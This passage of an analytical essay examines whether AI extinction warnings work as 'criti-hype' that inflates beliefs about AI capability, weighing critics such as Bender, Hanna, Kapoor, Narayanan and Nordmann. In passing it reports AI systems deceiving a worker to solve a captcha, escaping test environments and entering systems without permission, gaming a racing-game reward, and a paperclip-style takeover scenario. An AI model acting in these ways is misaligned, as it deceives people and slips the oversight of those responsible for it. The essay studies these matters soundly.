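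They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and had made them two years earlier, but they objected to its language. They argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" inflate what the programs can do and treat them as persons. People who think there is somebody behind the text will trust it when they shouldn't, and when it does harm they will blame the machine instead of the company that built it. Meanwhile, the companies go on taking data without permission, exploiting workers and gathering power. Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given".

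The critics had a strong case against the word "minds", since the letter gives no evidence for it. Their claim that such a warning makes readers trust a chatbot more is less secure. Their reply includes no test of this, and the warning might well make readers more suspicious.

Two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, applied Vinsel's word to the letter. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they called it "an example of criti-hype" because of its passage about human-competitive systems. GPT-4 was famous for its results on the American bar exam and medical licensing exam, but Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a test designed for people reveals little about how useful a language model is in practice. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do, and we can't assume the same of a program.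 In their view, the institute had helped to portray the companies as "creators of otherworldly tools" by repeating OpenAI's claim.

Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's article compares speculative harms in the letter with related harms that were already happening. The letter warned of floods of propaganda, but propagandists had more trouble distributing lies than writing them. Careless use was the more serious problem. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41. The letter asked about machines taking every job, while companies were already training image generators on artists' work without paying for it. Kapoor and Narayanan thought security holes were more pressing than AI escaping human control, since users had already got almost every chatbot to leak confidential details.

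That last contrast is not clear-cut, because they also warned that hackers might use AI assistants to shut down systems or spread worms across the internet, which in March 2023 was still a future risk. But this risk depended only on wider use of existing models, not on a leap in their capabilities, so anyone could check the underlying weakness at the time.

The Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which includes the question "Doesn't your letter just fuel AI hype?" Its answer strengthened the disputed claim by describing AI systems as "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", where the letter had described them as "becoming" human-competitive. The institute was more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that competes with the best humans at almost any task. It assumed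 that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many expected, but admitted, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

So the institute hedged its forecast but strengthened the claim that critics could check. It offered two pieces of evidence that were better than exam scores. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model built to design medicines could design biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented that GPT-4, with prompting, could trick a human worker into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Both examples show systems doing specific harmful things, but they fall well short of "a very wide variety of tasks".

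### The extinction statement as a sales pitch

On the day the shorter statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In DAIR's March reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors had blamed the letter on longtermism, the view that we should give great moral weight to the distant future, which they consider a dangerous ideology. Baker's charge is harsher because someone who disguises self-interest as alarm presumably knows it, whereas people can hold an ideology in good faith.

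Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the press, had already explained how the marketing might work. In *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published by Techdirt in April 2023, she collected remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, including his description of the worst case as "lights out for all of us". She then adapted the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument about Facebook, that advertisers will want to buy space on a platform if critics say it can persuade anyone of anything. Similarly, a company whose machine might become superintelligent may attract investors and future employees.

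The comparison is imperfect because advertisers want the power that alarms critics, while nobody wants extinction. A warning of extinction would appeal only to investors who think that a company trying to build such a dangerous machine will have something very profitable to sell along the way. Some investors may well think this, but others may expect lawsuits and bans.

Meta doesn't fit the marketing theory well. It also builds AI models, but none of its leaders signed the May statement, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said that AI doomism was becoming hard to tell from "an apocalyptic religion". If fear of extinction sold AI, Meta was passing up publicity, much as Roco and Smalley did when they attacked the grey goo story. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed the statement, and most of them presumably weren't selling language models.

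Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and a former Google researcher, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on a sales motive. "Ghost stories are contagious," she said, as quoted by OODA Loop. "It's really exciting and stimulating to be afraid." This would explain why the idea spread so quickly among people with nothing to gain from it. It doesn't show whether the idea is true, since an accurate warning may also be exciting.

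Many people who warn about AI also answer the sales theory by saying they were worried before there was a product. The pause letter cites books by Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell that came out years before ChatGPT, so it is hard to believe that anyone invented the fear to promote chatbots. But some of the people who warn about AI also sell it. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that OpenAI employees who were concerned about safety left to found Anthropic, which now sells models. An early warning can also be wrong. Drexler described grey goo long before anybody had nanotechnology to sell.

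Many of the people who give these warnings also want development to stop, which would be an odd request if they were trying to sell AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known, thought the pause letter too mild and wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Weiss-Blatt replies that people like him are selling the panic itself. Even if she is right, he isn't selling OpenAI's product. The pause letter is more ambiguous, because the pause would have stopped the training of stronger models and left GPT-4 on sale. OpenAI could have gone six months without worrying about a better rival, though this would have been a side effect of where the institute set the limit.

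### Bender and Hanna on doomers and boosters

Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR, develop the charge in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, arguing that AI hype needs worst-case scenarios as well as rosy ones. Boosters promise a companion like the charming operating system in the film *Her*, while doomers expect HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both assume science fiction is about to come true. Bender and Hanna say there is little basis for this, so they see no point in arguing over whether the artificial minds will be friendly. López had found the same pattern in writing about nanotechnology, where critics accepted the imaginary machine but predicted a different outcome.

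Bender and Hanna's book opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" that leaves people in awe of the companies and unaware of the harm those companies do. They would rather talk about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her because facial recognition software had wrongly matched her to a car thief.

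The critics are right that nobody at the forum had measured anything, and the answers varied about as widely as possible. But the question is still a real one. Governments have to plan for some events that have never happened, and they can only guess at the odds. Poor guesses are a reason to distrust the numbers, but not to conclude that the risk is zero.

Their most precise criticism is in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which accuses "AI doomers" of relying on "junk science" from corporate laboratories. It singles out the Microsoft paper and OpenAI's reports on GPT-4, the sources the pause letter cites for its claim about human-competitive systems. OpenAI said its models could solve problems that were not in their training data, but it kept the data secret, so nobody outside the company could check. The objection is a good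 one because it identifies where a company's claim entered a warning and why readers couldn't verify it.

Bender and Hanna also say that language models have no understanding of their own text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compare them to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. This matters less than they suppose, because software can do harm without understanding anything. A computer virus, for example, can shut down a hospital. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of test environments or got into real computer systems without permission, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Even if the models didn't understand what they were doing, the intrusions were still a problem for the owners of those systems.

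### Where the critics disagree

The critics all talk about hype, but they disagree about whether the people giving the warnings are sincere. Baker thinks the alarm is a disguise. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, called the May statement a bluff by people shouting "hold me back!" and then told Popular Science, "They mean well. Most of them." The ghost stories Whittaker describes spread best among people who are really frightened. Bender and Hanna say that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". This seems the most sensible position, because a charge of criti-hype doesn't depend on motive.

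The two pairs also disagree about how well the technology works. Bender and Hanna accept that some machine learning is useful, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists read scans, but they give language models very little credit. Kapoor and Narayanan gave them more. They expected new capabilities to come from linking existing models to thousands of applications, and noted that a model about as good as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They thought the institute had overestimated the models, but Bender and Hanna think it misunderstood what kind of thing the models are. If a language model turned out to reason well, Bender and Hanna would therefore have to give up a central part of their case, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan would only have to revise an estimate.

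DAIR, Kapoor and Narayanan, and Bender and Hanna all complain that extinction warnings draw attention away from present-day harms, but for different reasons. In a tweet that Techdirt quotes, Narayanan called the fears "valid long-term concerns" that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" to divert attention. Bender and Hanna don't think the fears are valid at all. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be as reckless to attend only to present harms as to ignore them. Experiments can test whether the warnings distract people, but not whether they are exaggerated, because even an accurate warning can distract people.

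### Marcus's own goal

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at New York University, signed the pause letter and still wants society to work much harder on AI safety. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that many of his allies who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up by announcing that AGI was almost here.

Marcus argues that the people warning about AI danger looked independent of the companies and had influence in Washington, so their predictions were "essentially free publicity". In his account, companies that only professed to care about safety grew rich on the promise of AGI, and the White House came to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is the dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted the use of its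 models for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Hegseth then made a deal with OpenAI. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype", and fears that governments will now fight wars using technology that doesn't work reliably.

Marcus says only "perhaps", and he has no direct evidence that Hegseth was listening to the warners. The companies were making large promises of their own, and Hegseth may also have wanted the models because they were already useful to him. As with nanotechnology funding during the grey goo scare, we don't know what would have happened without the warnings.

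A warning about AGI can also backfire if it is true. If AGI were two years away, telling a defence secretary so could make him more determined to get it first. Marcus therefore needs separate evidence that the warners were wrong, and he reprints a list of failings from the summer of 2025. Language models miscounted letters, made illegal chess moves and invented facts, and a second-hand Atari console could beat one at chess. These failings were fair evidence against describing that summer's models as nearly human, but they are weaker evidence about the next three years because they don't show how fast engineers are fixing them.

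Many people who warn about AI say they aren't Marcus's target. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports on interviews with 20 people who study or promote AI safety, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought AGI arriving at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough to have many people working on the problem. Most of the interviewees who discussed their forecasts had moved their dates slightly later. Marcus says even ten or twenty years is not a lot, so his view and Russell's seem fairly close.

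But the reply doesn't cover everyone who warns about AI, because some of them think AGI is near, and some of those work at the companies trying to build it. Toner also observed that forecasts across the field had shortened from many decades to between a few years and twenty. Another interviewee, Daniel Kokotajlo, is the lead author of a forecast called "AI 2027".

### The Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He evidently expected to be accused of criti-hype, because he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes a passage in which he wrote that, if anything, executives and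 senior researchers toned down their fears for the press. Mint reported that the post had more than 125 million views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Scripps News misreported this as "under 10%".

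Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", and that the worst a current model could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. Hubinger also said that current models posed no extinction threat. Their larger claims were about future systems. Coxon expected that there would "soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything", and he feared a system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it. They claimed less for current models than the pause letter had claimed for GPT-4 three and a half years earlier, although the models were now much stronger.

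Critics made the charge within days. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour wrote that insiders who talk of extinction mean that their work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". A columnist in Dagens PS's *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* pointed out that Anthropic was about to go public in what might be the largest stock market listing in history. In October, Serazio (2026) made the argument to *Fortune*'s business readers in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

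The charge that AI warnings serve as advertising fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He also wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", a criticism most firms would not want investors to hear before a listing. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so this defence doesn't extend to him. But Anthropic made little use of the warning as advertising that day. When CNN asked for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post in which Hubinger said that there was little chance of present-day AI gaining such power.

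The columnist in Dagens PS has a better argument about Hubinger's number. In August 2025 a Swedish investment site listed the 44 shares with the most room to rise according to analysts' price targets, which implied an average gain of 59%. A year later none had reached its target, and the group had fallen while the market rose. The columnist asks why we should trust a probability of extinction when experts with quarterly reports and price histories do this badly. We probably shouldn't put much trust in the figure. But the columnist also concedes that every such forecast is wrong by an unknown amount in an unknown direction, so the risk might be higher or lower than Hubinger thinks.

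The freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) opens *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* with "Don't believe the criti-hype" and defines the term as hyperbolic self-criticism used to promote the power of technology. Jones is accusing insiders of boasting on purpose, whereas Vinsel had complained about outside critics who carelessly repeated the companies' boasts. Jones's definition also makes motive part of the charge, so a sincere warning could no longer count as criti-hype, however exaggerated.

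Jones complains that Coxon gave no evidence, but Coxon cited a trend, the recent progress in hacking and research, and a mechanism, self-improvement. Forecasts usually have to rest on this kind of evidence, though it falls far short of establishing a date before 2030. Jones is less sceptical than his opening suggests. Near the end he calls the existential threat "very real" and warns of "rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure". That is also a claim about AI capability, and he gives no evidence for it.

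## Whether a warning commits the speaker to a claim about capability

When Jones warned of "rogue AI building bioweapons", he could have meant that this is happening now, that it will happen, or only that it could. Anyone who accuses him of hype has to establish which he meant, because the accusation depends on what he stated or implied about AI's capability, and people use "imply" loosely.

### Entailment, presupposition and suggestion

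Philosophers of language distinguish several ways a speaker can convey something. Suppose a security officer says, "The model broke into the bank again." The sentence entails that the model can break into that bank, which means it must be true if the sentence is. By saying "again", the officer presupposes, or takes for granted, that the model had broken in before. A listener may also gather that the bank is careless about security. This is an implicature, something the officer suggests without saying.

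The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes two tests for telling these apart. One is to turn the sentence into a denial, a question or an "if" clause. An officer who says "The model didn't break into the bank again" no longer claims a new break-in but still takes the earlier one for granted. The other is to try taking the extra content back. The officer could add "although the bank's security is excellent" without contradiction, but could hardly add "although it had never broken in before".

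People who warn about AI, like any speakers, can mislead through what they suggest even when everything they say is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers that she has to work, meaning that she isn't going. If she does have to work but knows that she will be at the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying.

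The signatories of the 22-word extinction statement of May 2023 asked for priority to go to "the risk of extinction from AI". Someone who uses a phrase beginning with "the" normally takes for granted that the thing it describes exists. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a sentence is false when that thing doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell thought that "The King of France is bald" is false if France has no king, while P. F. Strawson thought it is neither true nor false. On either view, the signatories were committed to there being some risk of extinction from AI, but not to any claim about ChatGPT.

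An opponent who replies that the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority also assumes that the risk exists. To reject that assumption, the opponent has to deny the risk instead of arguing about priorities. Bender and Hanna do something like this when they refuse to discuss whether artificial minds will be friendly. Vinsel's complaint can similarly be read as saying that technology critics presuppose that a product works when they argue about whether it will be good for us.

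Listeners often accept a presupposition without noticing. If a new colleague mentions that her sister is visiting, most people take it that she has a sister. Philosophers call this accommodation, and it could plausibly explain how people pick up a claim about AI that nobody had argued for. Experiments would have to test whether readers of warnings do this.

### When danger requires capability

Someone who says "This system is dangerous now" is committed to the claim that the system can cause harm, but not to the claim that it is skilled, because causing harm doesn't always take skill.

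Some harms require a capable system. An AI system that attacks a computer network has to find a weakness and exploit it before anyone stops it. One that designs a chemical weapon has to propose a compound that is poisonous and that somebody can actually make. Taking over from humanity would need the most skill. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, retells Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. The machine takes resources from everything else, and since people would try to switch it off, it also has to defeat them. A machine that couldn't outplan its opponents would lose, so anyone who says that an existing system could take over is claiming that it is already enormously capable.

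A warning about AI commits the speaker only to the skill that the particular harm requires. The model that generated designs for biochemical weapons in 2022 was a tool for designing medicines, and people could be right to worry about it without believing that it understood anything. Hacking a clinic that never updates its software takes much less skill than hacking a bank. Someone who warns that AI can hack hasn't claimed that it is nearly human, though a salesman might like the public to hear it that way.

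Other harms come from a system's weakness, like those caused by MIDAS, Michigan's fraud detector, and the many other failing systems that researchers have documented. Asking whether the danger would grow or shrink if the system worked better helps tell the two kinds apart. A better MIDAS would have done less harm, while a better program for breaking into banks would be more dangerous. Some warnings involve both kinds of harm. A company that gives an AI agent broad access to its servers might fear both that the agent will delete the customer database by mistake and that it will find a way around the access controls.

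The Brookings commentary closely links the size of the danger to capability. Narrow systems already do things their developers didn't intend. A program trained to score points in a racing game, for example, learned to circle and collect points without ever finishing the race. The commentary argues that such a mistake by a narrow system can do only limited harm, even when the consequences are dire, whereas a general system with the wrong goal could do vastly more.

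That is true of a racing game, but it leaves out how much people let the system control. A crude program that launches nuclear missiles whenever its radar reports an attack would have almost no skill, yet it could start a war by mistaking a flock of geese for bombers. So even a warning of extinction doesn't strictly entail that AI is, or will be, very capable. In practice, most people who give such warnings do have powerful systems in mind, as the Center for AI Safety did, and it is fair to hold them to that claim. It would be unfair to hold someone worried about the missile program to it, because their concern is that the program is too stupid to trust.

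### Forecasts and conditional warnings

Someone who says that AI systems will be dangerous by 2030, and means that their skills will make them dangerous, is committed to those skills arriving by 2030 but not to any present system having them. Coxon was therefore consistent when he feared extinction by the end of the decade but saw no risk of it today. A critic who points out that today's models can't take over the world does not contradict him.

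A conditional warning commits the speaker to less. "If systems reach this level, harm may follow" links a capability to a harm, and a person can accept that link while doubting that the capability will ever arrive. The Brookings commentary, for example, published in July 2025, calls the prospect of general intelligence and superintelligence remote and says the AI industry is "not very close" to systems that could threaten us. It still concludes that building such systems would be extremely risky until researchers have made progress on getting them to pursue the goals people intend. Its description of what AI agents can do is now well out of date. Its advice that there is plenty of time depends on that description, but its conditional warning doesn't.

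A warning that begins with "if" can still assume a capability. Someone who says "If AI keeps getting better at designing weapons, terrorists will use it" assumes that AI is already getting better at designing weapons, because "keeps" implies that the improvement has begun. "If AI's mastery of persuasion falls into the wrong hands" likewise assumes that AI has mastered persuasion. A speaker can avoid this by making the capability part of the condition, as in "If AI masters persuasion, and a dictator gets hold of it". In a simpler example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Presupposition*, someone who says "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" hasn't assumed that there is a knave.

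Even a carefully worded conditional can suggest more than it states. People seldom discuss what would follow from something they think will never happen, so a listener may reasonably infer that the speaker considers the capability a real prospect. The speaker can cancel this suggestion by adding that they doubt it will happen. If they don't, critics have some reason for suspicion. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* discusses insinuation, in which a speaker keeps the risky part of a message off the record. When George W. Bush criticised the Supreme Court's Dred Scott decision, he insinuated that he was willing to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that protected abortion. Similarly, a speaker could frighten an audience with talk of machines about to outsmart us, then answer a sceptic by pointing out that every sentence began with "if".

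*Strategic Polysemy* uses "strategic" to cover foreseeable effects as well as intended ones, so a sincere speaker can also be at fault. This seems partly right, because a speaker who knows an audience will misunderstand a warning, and could easily prevent that, shares the blame if it happens. But audiences infer many things, and a speaker who has said plainly that the machines in the warning don't exist and may never exist seems to owe nothing more to listeners who believe in them anyway.

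### How a 5% risk can come from someone who expects no such machine

Numbers make the commitments easier to see. The ones that follow are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that sufficiently capable AI systems will exist by some date, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they do. Suppose too that this kind of catastrophe can't happen without such systems. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe, given capability) = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

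The researcher puts the risk at 5% and may think that is far too high, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. But the researcher also thinks there is an 80% chance that the systems won't arrive by that date. A listener who hears only "a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI" can't tell this, because people with quite different beliefs about the technology could give the same figure.

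| Chance that the capability arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

The top row describes someone who is certain that powerful AI is coming and thinks it will probably be safe, which is close to what a confident AI company might tell its investors. The bottom row describes someone who thinks powerful AI is very unlikely to arrive but would certainly be fatal if it did.

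A catastrophe can't be more probable than the capability it requires, so someone who puts the risk at 5% must give the capability at least a 5% chance. This commitment is modest for low figures but grows with the number. If Hubinger had highly capable systems in mind when he gave his figure for extinction, he must think there is a more than 10% chance that they will arrive within the next decade, and a much higher chance unless he thinks they would almost certainly kill us. The guest at Schumer's Senate forum who gave a 90% chance of doom can't claim to have no opinion about whether the technology will work.

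A small probability can also be higher than the evidence supports. If the evidence supported only a 2% chance of the capability, the invented researcher's 20% would be ten times too high, and the risk would be 0.5%. The 20% estimate would still be AI hype, though much milder than announcing that the capability is almost here. Once someone giving a conditional warning puts a probability on the "if", others can fairly ask where the number came from.

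### Nordmann's objection: the "if" that disappears

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks that people who start with a conditional claim seldom keep it conditional. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes an "if and then" syndrome in writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer starts a sentence with a technical development that is merely possible, then gives a consequence that seems to demand immediate attention. By the end of the sentence, the development looks inevitable. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

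His clearest example is about immortality. It is fair to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts today's research into immortality is complicit in murder, even though no treatment exists yet. His example from AI is that if machines come to act more independently, we need to adjust our criminal codes to hold them responsible.

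In the invented example, the capability has only a 20% chance of arriving. Foreshortening means treating its arrival as settled, and someone who does this will act as though the risk were 25% instead of 5%. The conditional warning contains only the 25% figure. Nordmann is right that this gives nobody a reason to act until they also have some idea of how likely the capability is to arrive.

Sometimes a writer's choice of conjunction removes the "if". Nordmann quotes James Wilsdon, of the think tank Demos, who wrote of the moment "as the technologies for human enhancement start moving" out of science fiction into the laboratory and eventually the marketplace. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Presupposition* lists "as", in this sense, among the words that show a speaker is taking something for granted. Here Wilsdon takes for granted that the move is under way. He was not an uncritical enthusiast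 and wanted an open, democratic debate about the technologies, which may be why he wrote as though there were already something to debate.

A rising trend can have the same effect. The draft minutes of one workshop on brain-computer links noted that patients could transmit 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and that the state of the art had since reached 40, or about five letters. At a similar rate of progress, they might match natural speech by 2020. Besides objecting that trends can stop, Nordmann pointed out that the patients were spelling out words by concentrating. He saw no path from there to sending thoughts directly, because it wasn't clear that science had made any progress in finding thoughts in the brain. A forecaster therefore has to show that the trend measures the ability being forecast. The same applies when someone cites progress on programming tests as evidence that AI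 will be able to run a government.

Nordmann blames supporters and opponents of enhancement equally, because both "validate" a future before they praise or condemn it. Two years later, in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), he and Arie Rip, who studied science policy at the University of Twente, observed that scholars who discuss the ethics of nanotechnology "lend further credibility to its power and promise", and that its most visionary promoters are therefore the first to call for such discussion. Vinsel named this charge criti-hype twelve years later. Nordmann and Rip offered no evidence on whether the credibility scholars lent ever helped anyone raise money.

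Some people leave the "if" out of their warnings on principle. *No Future for Nanotechnology?* (Nordmann, 2008) describes the view of the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who thought that people never find a coming catastrophe credible while they see it as one of several possible futures. Dupuy wanted them to see it as fixed, and to be moved to act by an image of the future that was repulsive and credible enough. His historical model was the nuclear arms race, in which fear of an accidental war may have pushed governments towards arms control.

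The nuclear case is a poor model for warnings about machines that nobody has built, because nuclear weapons existed and people could fear an accidental war without exaggerating what a bomb does. Someone who applied Dupuy's method to an unbuilt machine would have to present its arrival as certain, which is more than anyone knows. If the danger came from the machine's abilities, the warning would be criti-hype even though the speaker meant well.

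### Whether to prepare before the capability arrives

Nordmann concluded that ethical concern is scarce and that we shouldn't waste it on "incredible futures". The usual reply is that some preparations take longer than the notice we will get. If learning to control a certain kind of machine takes ten years, and clear evidence that the machine is coming appears only three years ahead, people who wait for the evidence will be seven years late. Nordmann and Rip quote a version of this reply from the editors of a book on nanoethics, who wrote that even if advanced nanotechnology is a remote possibility, its scenarios are disruptive enough to "merit consideration", and that being unprepared would be worse than raising a concern that turns out to be irrelevant.

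Nordmann and Rip answer that this overlooks opportunity costs, meaning what else the same people could have done with their time. While ethicists were busy with devices that might one day read our thoughts, few of them had looked at deep-brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease with implanted electrodes and can also alter a patient's mood and even personality. They had also paid little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how doctors and hospitals dealt with patients.

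This rejoinder is a good answer to anyone who thinks that worrying takes no effort away from other problems. But it can't show that a warning is hype, because it is about how to divide effort and would apply just as well if the speculative danger were real. Similarly, two hospitals can compete for one grant without either exaggerating how ill its patients are.

The argument also depends on the disputed probability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage and that early research would cut the risk by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. The research would then prevent 10 units of damage on average. If the same people could prevent only 3 units by working on present-day harms, they should do the early research. If a critic then showed that the chance of the capability is 2% and not 20%, the research would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.4% and prevent 1 unit,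 so they should work on present-day harms. The warner and the critic could agree about precaution and opportunity costs and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how likely the capability is.

The Brookings commentary accepts the conditional warning but recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent problems, because general AI seemed a long way off. If general AI is closer than expected, the same warning would support the opposite advice.

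Nordmann allowed that some talk of the future deserves attention, such as talk of global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. Then they looked for ways to stop it, rather than calling for a new ethics of life under water. The important question about the sentence "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be submerged" is whether the trends will continue, and we can investigate that now.

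Warnings about AI fall somewhere between global warming and the immortality pill, because there is a trend to investigate, but a takeover would need abilities that nobody has demonstrated. Nordmann also suggested judging the visions behind research that is already funded, whatever one thinks of the more distant scenarios. General AI clearly qualifies. Brookings described an industry consensus that powerful systems that could do a wide variety of cognitive tasks were only years away. The industry's goals are a reason to examine its forecasts, but they aren't evidence that the forecasts are correct.

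### "We cannot rule it out"

Somebody who says "We cannot rule it out" is committed only to the claim that the available evidence doesn't prove the thing impossible. That is true of many things, including grey goo, since Drexler's replicators broke no known law of physics. Nordmann points out that writers on nanotechnology often slid from physical possibility (what the laws of nature allow) to technical possibility (what people can actually build).

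Nordmann criticized an argument about AI on similar grounds. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that it seemed "at least as unwarranted" to assume that AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. Bostrom argued that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that might prove false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann paraphrased this as the principle that if we can't be sure something is impossible, we have sufficient reason to take it seriously. He compared it to the creationist's demand that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or teach creationism as one more unproven theory.

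The comparison is harsh. Bostrom was warning against overconfidence, and his advice not to plan for 2050 on the firm assumption that human-level AI wouldn't exist looks sensible today. Nordmann also treated him as inferring that the two possibilities were equally likely, which Bostrom didn't quite say. But Nordmann's stated principle was right. "Not impossible" is compatible with a chance of one in two or one in a trillion, and sensible people would treat these very differently. Saying that the catastrophe would be so terrible that any chance is too high doesn't help, because anybody could then demand our attention by inventing a worse one.

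The phrase "we cannot rule it out" can suggest different things depending on who says it. Listeners usually assume that a speaker would make a stronger claim if the evidence allowed it, so the phrase may suggest that the speaker doesn't know whether the danger is likely. But people don't usually mention every remote possibility, so raising this one suggests that it is worth worrying about. The phrase conveys something specific when it comes from a laboratory that has spent months testing whether a model can help make a pathogen and got mixed results. A commentator who has tested nothing may use the same words, so telling the two apart requires asking what each did to try to rule the danger out.

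### What it takes to refute a warning

If a warning does commit the speaker to a claim about capability, calling that claim hype or showing that it suits a company's interests doesn't settle whether it is true. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) contains arguments about whether such claims are true and arguments about whose interests they serve. Following Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, it argues that the idea of existential risk works mainly as an ideological distraction from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. That could be right whether or not dangerous systems are coming.

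His other argument does bear on that question. He finds no case from 2023 to 2025 of an AI system sustaining self-improvement without human direction. Human teams had designed every major advance in architecture, and the cost of each improvement was rising. In the invented example, this is a reason to lower the 20% chance that the capability arrives. He also says, without giving figures, that standard techniques were cutting the rate of catastrophic failures "by orders of magnitude" year after year. That would be a reason to lower the 25% chance that the capability, if it arrives, leads to catastrophe. Both are the right kind of objection because they concern the machines rather than the people talking about them.

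El Louadi's evidence stops in November 2025, so anyone who uses the argument now has to update it. He also emphasises the sixty years that have passed since the mathematician I. J. Good first described an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. For most of those years no computer could hold a conversation, so the lack of an explosion then is weak evidence about the next ten years. Even a complete record of failure wouldn't refute the conditional warning. To do that, a critic would have to show that such machines would be safe if they arrived, perhaps because defences would improve just as quickly.

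Refuting the capability claim doesn't always remove the danger. Even if Senator Merkley was wrong about what emotion recognition can do, a government could still believe the manufacturer and arrest the people the software flagged.

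## Whether people who read warnings come to think AI more capable

A test of criti-hype has to measure what people think AI can do separately from how much they fear it. Someone who reads that AI may one day wipe out humanity could come away with a higher opinion of today's chatbots, or could still think them clumsy and trust their makers less. The reader is more worried in both cases, but the warning has worked as an advertisement only in the first.

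The ideal experiment would randomly assign people to read either a warning about AI or a neutral text about AI of the same length, then ask them which of several tasks AI systems can do today. The list would include some tasks that the systems can do and some that they can't. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any large difference in their answers would probably be due to the texts. If readers of the warning said yes more often to every task, the warning would have inflated their beliefs. If they said yes more often only where yes was correct, they would have learned something true, and criti-hype would be the wrong word for it. A third group could read a company's advertisement, to compare the warning with real promotion.

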